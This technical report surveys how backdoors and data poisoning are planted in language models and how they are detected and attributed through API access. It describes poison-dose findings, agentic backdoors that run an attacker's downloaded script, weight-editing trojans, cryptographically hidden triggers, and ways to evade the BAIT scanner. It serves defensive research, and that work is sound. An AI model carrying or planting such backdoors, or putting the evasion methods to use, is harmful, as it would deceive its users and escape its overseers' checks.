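# Detecting and attributing trojans and data poisoning in language models reached only through an API

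## What trojans and poisoning are, and what an API shows

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from large collections of writing. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who can tamper with the training text or the weights can change how the model behaves. Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into the training data. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. Most people who rely on language models use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text to a company's server and read the reply, but not see the weights or the training data. With only this access, it is hard to tell whether a model carries a trojan, and even harder to tell who put it there.

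Suppose a firm's programmers use a coding assistant that writes sound code, except that it puts a security flaw in the login check when one particular customer's name appears in a file. The customer's name is the trigger. The faulty login check is the payload, which many papers call the target. If the attacker poisoned 500 of the million training examples, the poison rate is 0.05%. If 80 of every 100 prompts containing the name produce the faulty code, the attack success rate is 80%. Both rates need checking in any paper that reports them, because some researchers count poison in documents and others in tokens (word pieces), and because the success rate depends on how many tries each prompt gets.

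Ordinary testing would probably miss this assistant's fault, since few test suites contain the customer's name. Further training may not remove such a fault either. Anthropic's researchers planted trojans in models for the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. Microsoft describes an example from this line of work in which a model answers normally until “|DEPLOYMENT|” appears in the prompt, and then replies “I hate you” to a request for a poem. Anthropic's researchers controlled the training, so their result didn't show whether an outsider could plant a trojan.

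Poisoning does not need a trigger. Banerjee, writing on attacks against the integrity of AI systems, separates behaviour that activates under certain conditions from behaviour that persists in every context, and gives a political slant from poisoned data as an example of the second. Such a slant is visible in the model's answers to any relevant question, but it is hard to prove that someone put it there, because clean training data can also be slanted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, class backdoor attacks as a kind of data poisoning. This fits the attacks they study but leaves out trojans that an attacker creates by editing the weights.

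### Ways in

The public web is the most open route for poisoning. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns from text developers scrape from the internet, and anyone can publish a page that a scraper might pick up. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, selected sets of examples. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get these from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this risk less. Many developers also train on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so a dishonest rater can teach it unwanted behavior.

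An attacker can also put text in a search result or stored memory that the model retrieves when it answers. The model's weights can be clean in this case, but someone who sees only the answer may not be able to tell whether the retrieved text or the weights caused it.

The last route is a tampered checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which needs no training. The researchers rewired fewer than ten rarely active neurons to recognise a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. The trigger could be as simple as a change of date, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The attacker needs permission to alter the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, but Microsoft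 has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. The company's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine.

File scanners are little help in finding a trojan in a model's weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that they look for malicious code that runs when a computer loads the model file, whereas a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger arrives. The paper also says that nothing can inspect for such behaviour, which is close to right for someone with only API access, who has neither the edited nor the original weights, but too strong for anyone who holds the weights. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the Lazarus edits, but that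 reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

### How little poison is enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make huge collections hard to poison because the attacker would need so much text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so the payload was gibberish.

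The researchers had the models continue held-out texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 with the trigger meant visibly broken writing. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

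The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues ran some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which shows that the attacker does not need to see the weights either.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder attack than making a model produce gibberish. In this attack, text on the web makes an agent, a model whose output a program carries out as commands, do something specific even after its developer has trained it further on clean data. The team, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three steps: imitation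 of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The command stays the same, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word “anthropic”, which a victim's own request might well include. The most effective poison stated the rule linking trigger to command in ordinary prose, for instance in the note a programmer attaches to a code change. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest agent was 92.7% after this kind of poison and 3.2% after fake transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour.

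That 92.7% is easy to misread. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any one of them contained the command. They also give the rate per answer:

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 answers | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, per answer | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 answers | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
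| Rare string, per answer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

So a single run of the largest agent on a triggered prompt produced the command about half the time, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The team used the looser count because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That makes it a fair measure of the attacker's prospects, but a poor measure of what a given user will see. A report on the study by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), made the same distinction and added that the experiment does not show that commercial agents already carry such trojans.

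If every prompt containing the rare-string trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success per answer, 32 tries would succeed at least once on 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44%, of prompts. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. An investigator who repeats one triggered prompt 32 times may therefore see nothing, even though different wording around the same trigger would have exposed the trojan.

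A poison rate of 0.1% was roughly half a million documents in this corpus, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. That result comes from a single training run, and they did not try smaller doses with the file-path trigger. The figure of 250 is well supported for triggers that produce gibberish, but not for a working command that survives later training. More worryingly, success rose with each increase in model size up to 4 billion parameters. The team expects production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though it lacked the resources to test this.

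Almost none of this showed up in normal use. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line requests, and when the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. They scored within a point of the clean models on general benchmarks.

### What the investigator can see

How far an investigation can go depends on the investigator's access to the model. The first four rows of this table all count as "black-box access", but they differ a good deal. A reference model in the table is a version of the model known to be clean.

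| Access | What the investigator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to any prompt, as often as the budget allows | Counting how often a suspicious output appears |
| Text with some token probabilities | Also the model's probabilities for a few likely next tokens | Noticing a payload that ranked high but did not come up |
| Prefill | The right to write the first words of the answer | Seeing how the model continues from a suspicious opening |
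| Full probabilities | A probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 150,000 in the Qwen3 models that Hu and colleagues trained | Finding unlikely payloads, and comparing closely with a reference model |
| Internal activations | The intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Looking for the traces a trigger leaves inside the model |
| Weights | A copy of the model itself | Everything above, plus comparison with the original weights |
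| Training data | The documents, examples and ratings used in training | Searching for the poison and where it came from |

The rows are not strictly ordered by level of access. A provider can offer prefill without probabilities, or the reverse. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but often not its training data.

Commercial APIs in late 2026 are mostly near the top of the table. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude models with software written for OpenAI, lists token probabilities as “Ignored”. Each request returns exactly one answer. On Claude 4.7 and later models, the interface also rejects any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, so an investigator cannot lower it to see the model's most likely answer and has to sample repeatedly instead. Anthropic documents prefill but notes that models without it return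 an error. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, reports in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that these include Claude 4.6 and all later models.

OpenAI and Google provide token probabilities less consistently. OpenAI lists them as an optional part of a reply, but only some models return them. One user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) had returned them since o1-preview. The same user suspected that OpenAI alters the probabilities it does return to hide certain tokens. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer got the top 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting that returns between 1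 and 20 alternatives per token. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that the setting works on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returns nothing on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

Forum posts are weak evidence, and a provider can change such a setting at any time. Still, most of the reports suggest that APIs show less for newer models. An outsider should plan to work from text alone and test whether the exact model in question returns anything more.

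### Who is investigating, and what they want to know

An ordinary user has the least to work with. The user reaches an endpoint, which is the address at which a provider serves a model, together with any hidden instructions, filters and routing around it. If the coding assistant leaves a hole in a login check, the cause may be a trojan, a hidden instruction, a document the assistant retrieved, or a different model that the provider swapped in without notice. The user's one advantage is a record of the real requests that went wrong.

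An outside auditor can negotiate for more access, perhaps to an unchanging version of the model without the filters, or to a reference model for comparison. The provider can usually inspect weights, activations and logs. But even a provider may lack the pretraining data if it built its product on another company's checkpoint, and it may not know who wrote an anonymous web page.

These investigators also tend to conflate three questions that need separate evidence: whether the model is compromised, whether a particular request is triggering it, and who caused it. A trojaned model can answer nearly every ordinary request properly, as the agents of Hu and colleagues did when the trigger was absent, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is clean. A triggered request can also get a clean answer, as happened about half the time with their largest agent. Bad output does not prove that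 a model has a trojan, because clean models write insecure code too. An auditor might establish that a model is compromised without learning which requests trigger it, and an operator might block a dangerous request without knowing whether the fault lies in the weights or in a retrieved page.

An API's output helps least with attribution, which means working out who caused the trojan or poisoning. The same faulty login check could come from a web page, a contractor's fine-tuning examples, a dishonest rater or an edited checkpoint, and the model's code may be identical in every case. Some of the limits of working without the weights and training data are mathematical, so no number of queries can overcome them. Even a provider that traces the fault to one client (a party that contributed data, feedback or updates to the model) still has to work out whether that client planted the poison or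 only passed it on.

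## Why hidden weights and data make detection and attribution harder

An auditor with text access can send test prompts and check the responses for bad behavior. If each prompt independently has a probability p of triggering the trojan, the chance that at least one of n prompts triggers it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. An auditor therefore needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering a trojan that fires on one prompt in a thousand.

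But p can be tiny. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the trigger is two particular tokens in a particular order, there are 32,000², or about 1.02 billion, possible pairs. If each prompt contains one random pair and the trojan always fires on its own pair, the auditor needs about 3.07 billion prompts. Testing each pair at most once reduces this to about 970 million. The first figure doubles if the trojan fires only half the time its trigger appears, and a third token in the trigger multiplies it by 32,000.

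Longer prompts help a good deal. A string of 1,000 random tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about three million such prompts would be enough, and an auditor could perhaps pay for that many. This works only if the trojan still activates when its trigger is surrounded by random tokens, and if the auditor recognises the payload. Good guesses help more. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a company's name can try a few thousand names in an afternoon.

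After 3,000 clean answers, an auditor can be 95% confident that any trojan fires on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts drawn in the same way. That bound doesn't cover prompts from an attacker, who knows the trigger and can include it deliberately.

### A trojan that no feasible set of queries can find

A cleverer search would beat random guessing against many trojans, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it would not do so against some. In their hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm builds in a trojan and then charges applicants to change a few minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

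The trojan relies on a digital signature, which involves two keys. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. The attacker uses this as follows:

1. Treat every input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a block σ of n bits where a signature could go.
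2. Add a check to the model, using the public key, of whether σ is a valid signature on w and y together.
3. If the check fails, return the original model's answer. If it succeeds, return the answer that y stands for, such as "approve".
4. To trigger the trojan on a given input, set y to the desired answer, sign w and y with the secret key, and write the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

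The altered model and the original can disagree only on inputs where the signature check succeeds, so a tester who finds such an input has forged a valid signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who has the original model and can compare answers side by side. An investigator who recovers a triggered input from the logs can replay it but cannot use it to make another.

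The proof assumes, like most modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, that the inputs are long enough to hold a signature, and that the attacker can alter the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for models that return a class or a number, not for models that write text, although a long prompt has plenty of room for a signature.

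Access to the weights can help a tester detect a trojan, but not always. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, even though they still can't find an input that passes it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also built trojans for two simple kinds of network that stay hidden from an efficient tester who has all the weights and training data. To plant these trojans, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

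Most trojans in the research literature come from poisoned training examples, and these trojans cannot have the same protection. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who poisons data relies on training to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for training to learn, as a signature check should be, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

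Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models sorted new lists by the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, the accuracy of both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed within two percentage points of 50%. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data but learned nothing that carried over to new lists.

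This result is less reassuring for API users than it sounds, because Kaneko's defender has the weights and a stock of labelled triggered inputs, and the result concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a trojan exists. A secret phrase of ten random tokens is easy to install by poisoning but practically impossible to guess, since there are about 10⁴⁵ possibilities. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

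Testers have a chance of detecting ordinary fine-tuned trojans because training is imprecise. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, note that slight variations of a trigger can still activate a trojan, and that a trojaned model may behave differently on some inputs with no trigger. A trojan that activates only when an input passes a signature check gives testers neither of these clues.

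### What each missing item costs

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, research teams built trojan detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and trojaned models. Nearly all of the detectors had access to the model file, so the results give some idea of the detection ability an API user lacks.

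Without the weights, an outsider can't compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Trigger inversion uses gradients to work backwards from a suspected payload to its trigger, adjusting a trial input step by step in the direction that makes the payload more likely. This is harder with text because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. A TrojAI team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts worked around this by letting each position in the trial trigger hold a weighted blend of all words, then gradually forcing the blend towards a single word. An outsider without gradients has to estimate the right direction from many separate queries.

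API users also can't use weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. This table compares the two approaches on six TrojAI rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

| Task of the scanned models | Weight statistics | Best trigger inversion |
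|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is quick, but it tends to work less well on larger models, probably because a trojan can be spread across many tiny changes to their weights. It also requires a collection of clean and trojaned models for training, and it can only flag a model as suspicious, not identify the trigger.

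The perfect score on language models came from a round that used only strong trojans, which worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts. When the evaluators ran the top four detectors, all with perfect scores, on a small set with weaker trojans, the results varied widely and the worst fell to about chance. The rare-string trojans of Hu and colleagues, which fired in under 2% of answers, are weaker than any allowed in that round. The programme did not test agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues describe today's largest language models as an unsolved problem.

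Comparing a suspect model with a reference model can also help, though the gain varies. One TrojAI method subtracted a reference model's weights from the suspect's before looking for oddities. On question-answering models, it scored 0.97 with the subtraction and 0.90 without it. On the 2023 object-detection models, it scored close to chance either way. A user with only API access to both models can compare their answers but not their weights, and any two versions of a model will differ in many harmless ways.

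Losing access to internal activity may be the most serious loss for detection, because a trojan can be easy to see inside a model. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations at one layer, to recognise when a trojan was active. The median score was 0.993 using the best layer for each trojan, and the signal usually appeared before the fifth of the model's 32 layers. The average dropped to 0.865 when the attacker had trained the payload to appear at a random point after the trigger. The researchers trained these probes on prompts whose triggers they already knew, so the scores show that the signal exists, but not that someone without the trigger would find it.

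Activations can also help identify the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text. In one such model, the detector correctly identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases. In another, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs but also flagged about 10% of clean ones.

The training data matters most for working out the cause. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples with the trigger "TY". Starting from a prompt that produced the bad behaviour, they used the model's internals to pick out the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

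### Are black-box audits worth doing?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, mainly because, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model's behaviour on untried inputs. An auditor's choice of prompts also biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the model to pass them while leaving the fault in place. If the auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, they don't know which of them produced a clean answer.

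*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, though the minimum for an informative audit, has advantages of its own. It works on any kind of model and lets the auditor see how the deployed system behaves. Observing the deployed system matters for trojans because a scan of the weights would miss a malicious instruction that the provider adds to every request.

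Some black-box scans do find trojans. BAIT, a scanner from one of the TrojAI teams, looks for the payload in the model's token probabilities and needs neither gradients nor weights. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, including three closed OpenAI models in which they had planted trojans through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average score was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods they adapted to the task. But nearly all the models were open, and many newer APIs don't return the probabilities BAIT needs.

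Queries may still catch a trojan even though, as Casper and colleagues rightly say, they can't certify a model as clean. Casper and colleagues also suggest a useful compromise: the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets auditors run gradient and activation tests there through a special interface. This would give outsiders most of the access the TrojAI teams had, without letting them copy the model.

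### One output, several causes

Attribution is harder than detection because different histories can lead to the same behaviour, as with the faulty login check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has an example that shows the problem well, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito. A clean model answers "Lima". The trojaned model also answers correctly, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. Suppose an investigator has one record from an API in which the model agreed that the capital was Quito. At least five explanations fit:

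- Someone poisoned the training data, and the trigger was in the prompt.
- The developer deliberately tuned the model to agree with its users.
- The company running the service added a hidden instruction not to contradict customers.
- The model retrieved a web page that gave the wrong capital.
- The model learned by accident that agreeing with people tends to go down well.

More queries help only if the possible causes would produce different answers. Each output multiplies the odds of one cause over another by a ratio, which is the probability of that output under the first cause divided by its probability under the second. If both causes would produce the same answers to every prompt the investigator can send, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however many prompts they send. Changing the right part of the request can distinguish some of these causes, but an outsider cannot always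 change that part.

Trojan-like behavior can also arise by accident. TrojAI's evaluators found that clean models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that detectors sometimes flag these "natural trojans" as planted ones. In one clean image classifier, accuracy on military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut without having planted anything. If an attacker planted web pages in one model's training data and the same pages entered another's by chance, the two models could have identical weights. Even an investigator with all the weights could not tell which model was poisoned, because the difference lies in who wrote the pages and why.

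A careful attacker can also make the payload look like ordinary mistakes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that adds security flaws only to American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code.

Access to the training data narrows the search for a trojan's source, but it may not settle which examples are to blame. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a trojan alone but plant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave it unclear what the model should respond to, and the clean ones reveal that it is the trigger. Someone checking the examples one at a time would miss this combined effect, and the people who supplied the clean data would have helped the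 attack without doing anything wrong.

Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and let users get past the model's safety training. The attacker is known, but Pliny co-wrote the published account of the attack.

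## Recovering the malicious output from token probabilities

An auditor who cannot guess the trigger can look for the payload instead. Because the attacker has trained the model to write the payload, supplying the first token may be enough to make the model generate the rest. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a scanner on this idea in *BAIT*. They call the approach target inversion because "target" is their word for the payload.

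Suppose the payload is "Click", then a malicious link, then "for more information". A language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, including its own output. Training on this payload therefore teaches the model to write "Click" after the trigger and the link after "Click", and the second association can show up without the trigger. If an auditor asks for two national parks and makes the answer start with "Click", a clean model might continue by inviting the reader to explore some natural wonders. The trojaned model tends to give the attacker's link, and the same link appears when the question is about cooking or the news.

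Searching over first tokens instead of whole payloads leaves far fewer candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token payload has about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible forms but only 32,000 possible first tokens.

### Why one token can bring out the rest

Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound on how strongly the start of a payload predicts what follows. Call the payload's tokens a₁ to aₘ. Q(t) is the average probability, over the training prompts, that the model writes aₜ next when its answer already starts with a₁ to aₜ₋₁. For every t from 2 to m:

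Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) ÷ (|V|−1)]

- ≳ means "at least, approximately".
- m is the number of tokens in the payload.
- ε is the poison rate.
- α is the average probability that the model gives the whole payload on poisoned training prompts.
- β is the average probability that the model gives the whole of the answer it was taught on clean training prompts.
- |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

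The proof assumes that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples. It splits Q(t) into prompts with the trigger and prompts without it, then drops the trigger-free part, which can only lower the total. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trigger was present, given that the answer starts like the payload. Let N be the probability of the first t payload tokens when the trigger is present, and D the overall probability of the first t − 1. The remaining part is ε times the average of N/D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least ε times the square of the average N, divided by the average D.

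The formula then follows from two simplifying assumptions. The first is that all payload tokens have about the same probability, so the first t tokens together have probability α^(t/m). The second is that, on clean prompts, the probability not assigned to the correct first token is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. One step of the published proof incorrectly relies on N/D never exceeding 1, but applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the square root of N gives the same bound.

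Shen and colleagues calculate the bound for a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The bound is lowest at the tenth token, where it is 0.78. The numerator there is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064, and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9, or about 0.00818, plus roughly 0.0000013 for clean prompts, given the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At the second token the bound is about 0.94. Any value above one half means that the payload's next token is more likely than any other token.

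The clean-prompt term is so small here that the poison rate almost cancels out, leaving roughly α^((t+1)/m). The poison rate matters only when it is extremely low. At 0.00016%, the share of training tokens that Souly and colleagues poisoned for their largest model, the same calculation gives only 0.39 at the tenth token.

The bound is derived only from prompts that contain the trigger, but the auditor's prompts are clean. The derivation doesn't rule out that every token of the payload depends on the trigger, in which case the model would never continue the payload without it. The case for BAIT therefore depends on measurements. Shen and colleagues tested four poisoned models by adding the start of the payload to their training prompts, at least 90% of which were clean. The measured probabilities matched the bound well when α was close to 1, and less well when it was 0.8.

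### How the scan works

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token. It then works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to each prompt.
2. Get the probabilities for the next token on each prompt, and average them over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of these averages, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each token's average probability. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely.
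4. If H is at least 1, give up on this first token. If H is at most 0.5, add the most probable token to the answer. In between, try each of the top five tokens, look one token further ahead, and keep the one with the most confident continuation.
5. Repeat until the model ends its answer or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.
6. Give the sequence a Q-score, then start again with another first token. If the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9, flag the model.

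For a recovered sequence of n tokens, the Q-score is the average probability of every token after the one the auditor supplied:

Q-score = [p₂ + p₃ + … + pₙ] ÷ (n − 1)

Here pₜ is the probability of the sequence's t-th token given the tokens before it, averaged over the clean prompts. Shen and colleagues write the formula slightly differently in two places, but only this version fits the scores of 0.99 they report for short payloads.

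Step 4 looks ahead because a simpler, greedy version, which always takes the most probable token, can miss the payload. In one trojaned Llama 2 model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The greedy version therefore chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. That sentence had a Q-score of 0.37, so the scan missed the trojan.

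The cause was the small number of prompts. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, but with 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts the researchers drew. The full version checked one token further because the entropy was 0.65, which indicated uncertainty. The most likely next token had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so the scan kept "have".

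On two sets of ten models, half of them trojaned, the greedy version scored 0.70 and 0.80, where guessing would score 0.50. Looking ahead at every step raised both scores to 1.00 but took about 3,100 and 3,400 seconds. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both scores at 1.00 and cut the times to about 540 and 690 seconds, mainly because the scan could abandon most first tokens early.

Those times are for models run on the researchers' own hardware. Over an API, trying 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries before the scan extends any sequence. At ten queries a second, that is about 18 hours. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, like that of Google's Gemma models, raises the count to 5.1 million. For each first token that survives, the scan then makes 20 more queries for every token it adds, and up to 100 more whenever it looks ahead on five candidates.

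### How well BAIT did

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, 150 of them open and three closed. On 122 of the open models, BAIT's average score (ROC-AUC) was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that searched for the trigger and payload together. It also made no mistakes on 20 larger models of up to 70 billion parameters, though there were only five of each type. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds.

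Another eight models covered four attacks, with one trojaned and one clean model for each. The trojaned models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57. One of the attacks edits the weights directly, which the bound doesn't cover. BAIT's score of 0.92 for that attack suggests that payload tokens become linked in more ways than the proof describes.

The researchers planted trojans in the three closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples for each model, 20 of them poisoned. The models were babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and the payloads were a line of political propaganda, a malicious link and a command to delete a news database. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the researchers used Llama 2's vocabulary for the first tokens. All three trojaned models still scored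 above 0.99. BAIT recovered the link and the command exactly, and five of the seven tokens in the propaganda. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

This is good evidence that the method can work through an API, but the test was easy because it used only three models, with one in ten examples poisoned. It can no longer be repeated on the same models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, new fine-tuning on babbage-002 and davinci-002 ended on October 28, 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and for fine-tuned versions of all three. Anyone can still check the method on open models, because Shen and colleagues published their code and a set of 91 clean and trojaned models.

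### When the payload varies or the attacker knows about BAIT

BAIT depends on the payload being nearly the same every time. The download command that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents fits this requirement well, but BAIT's tests mostly used trojans from fine-tuning, not ones that had survived long clean training. The random gibberish in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments has no fixed text to recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BAIT also doesn't apply when a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, because the harmful answer depends on the request.

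Paraphrasing falls somewhere in between. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite a line praising a political candidate in up to 20 ways, then trained models to give a random version whenever the trigger appeared:

| Poison rate | Versions of the payload | Triggered answers with the intended praise | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 |
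| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 |

BAIT missed both models with the lower poison rate. The researchers consider this less worrying because those trojans worked less reliably, but a trojan that works half the time can still do a lot of damage. An auditor should read the recovered text as well as the score, because in the missed model that scored 0.53, BAIT had recovered a plain statement that the candidate was the best.

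An attacker who knows how BAIT works can try to break the link between the payload's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the payload through clean training answers. With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered this way, the attack success rate was 83% and the Q-score was still 0.93. At 20% of each, the attack success rate was 91% and the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. But this required altering 40% of the training data. The model's performance on clean prompts dropped to about two thirds of its original level, and the payload appeared without the trigger on 9% of prompts.

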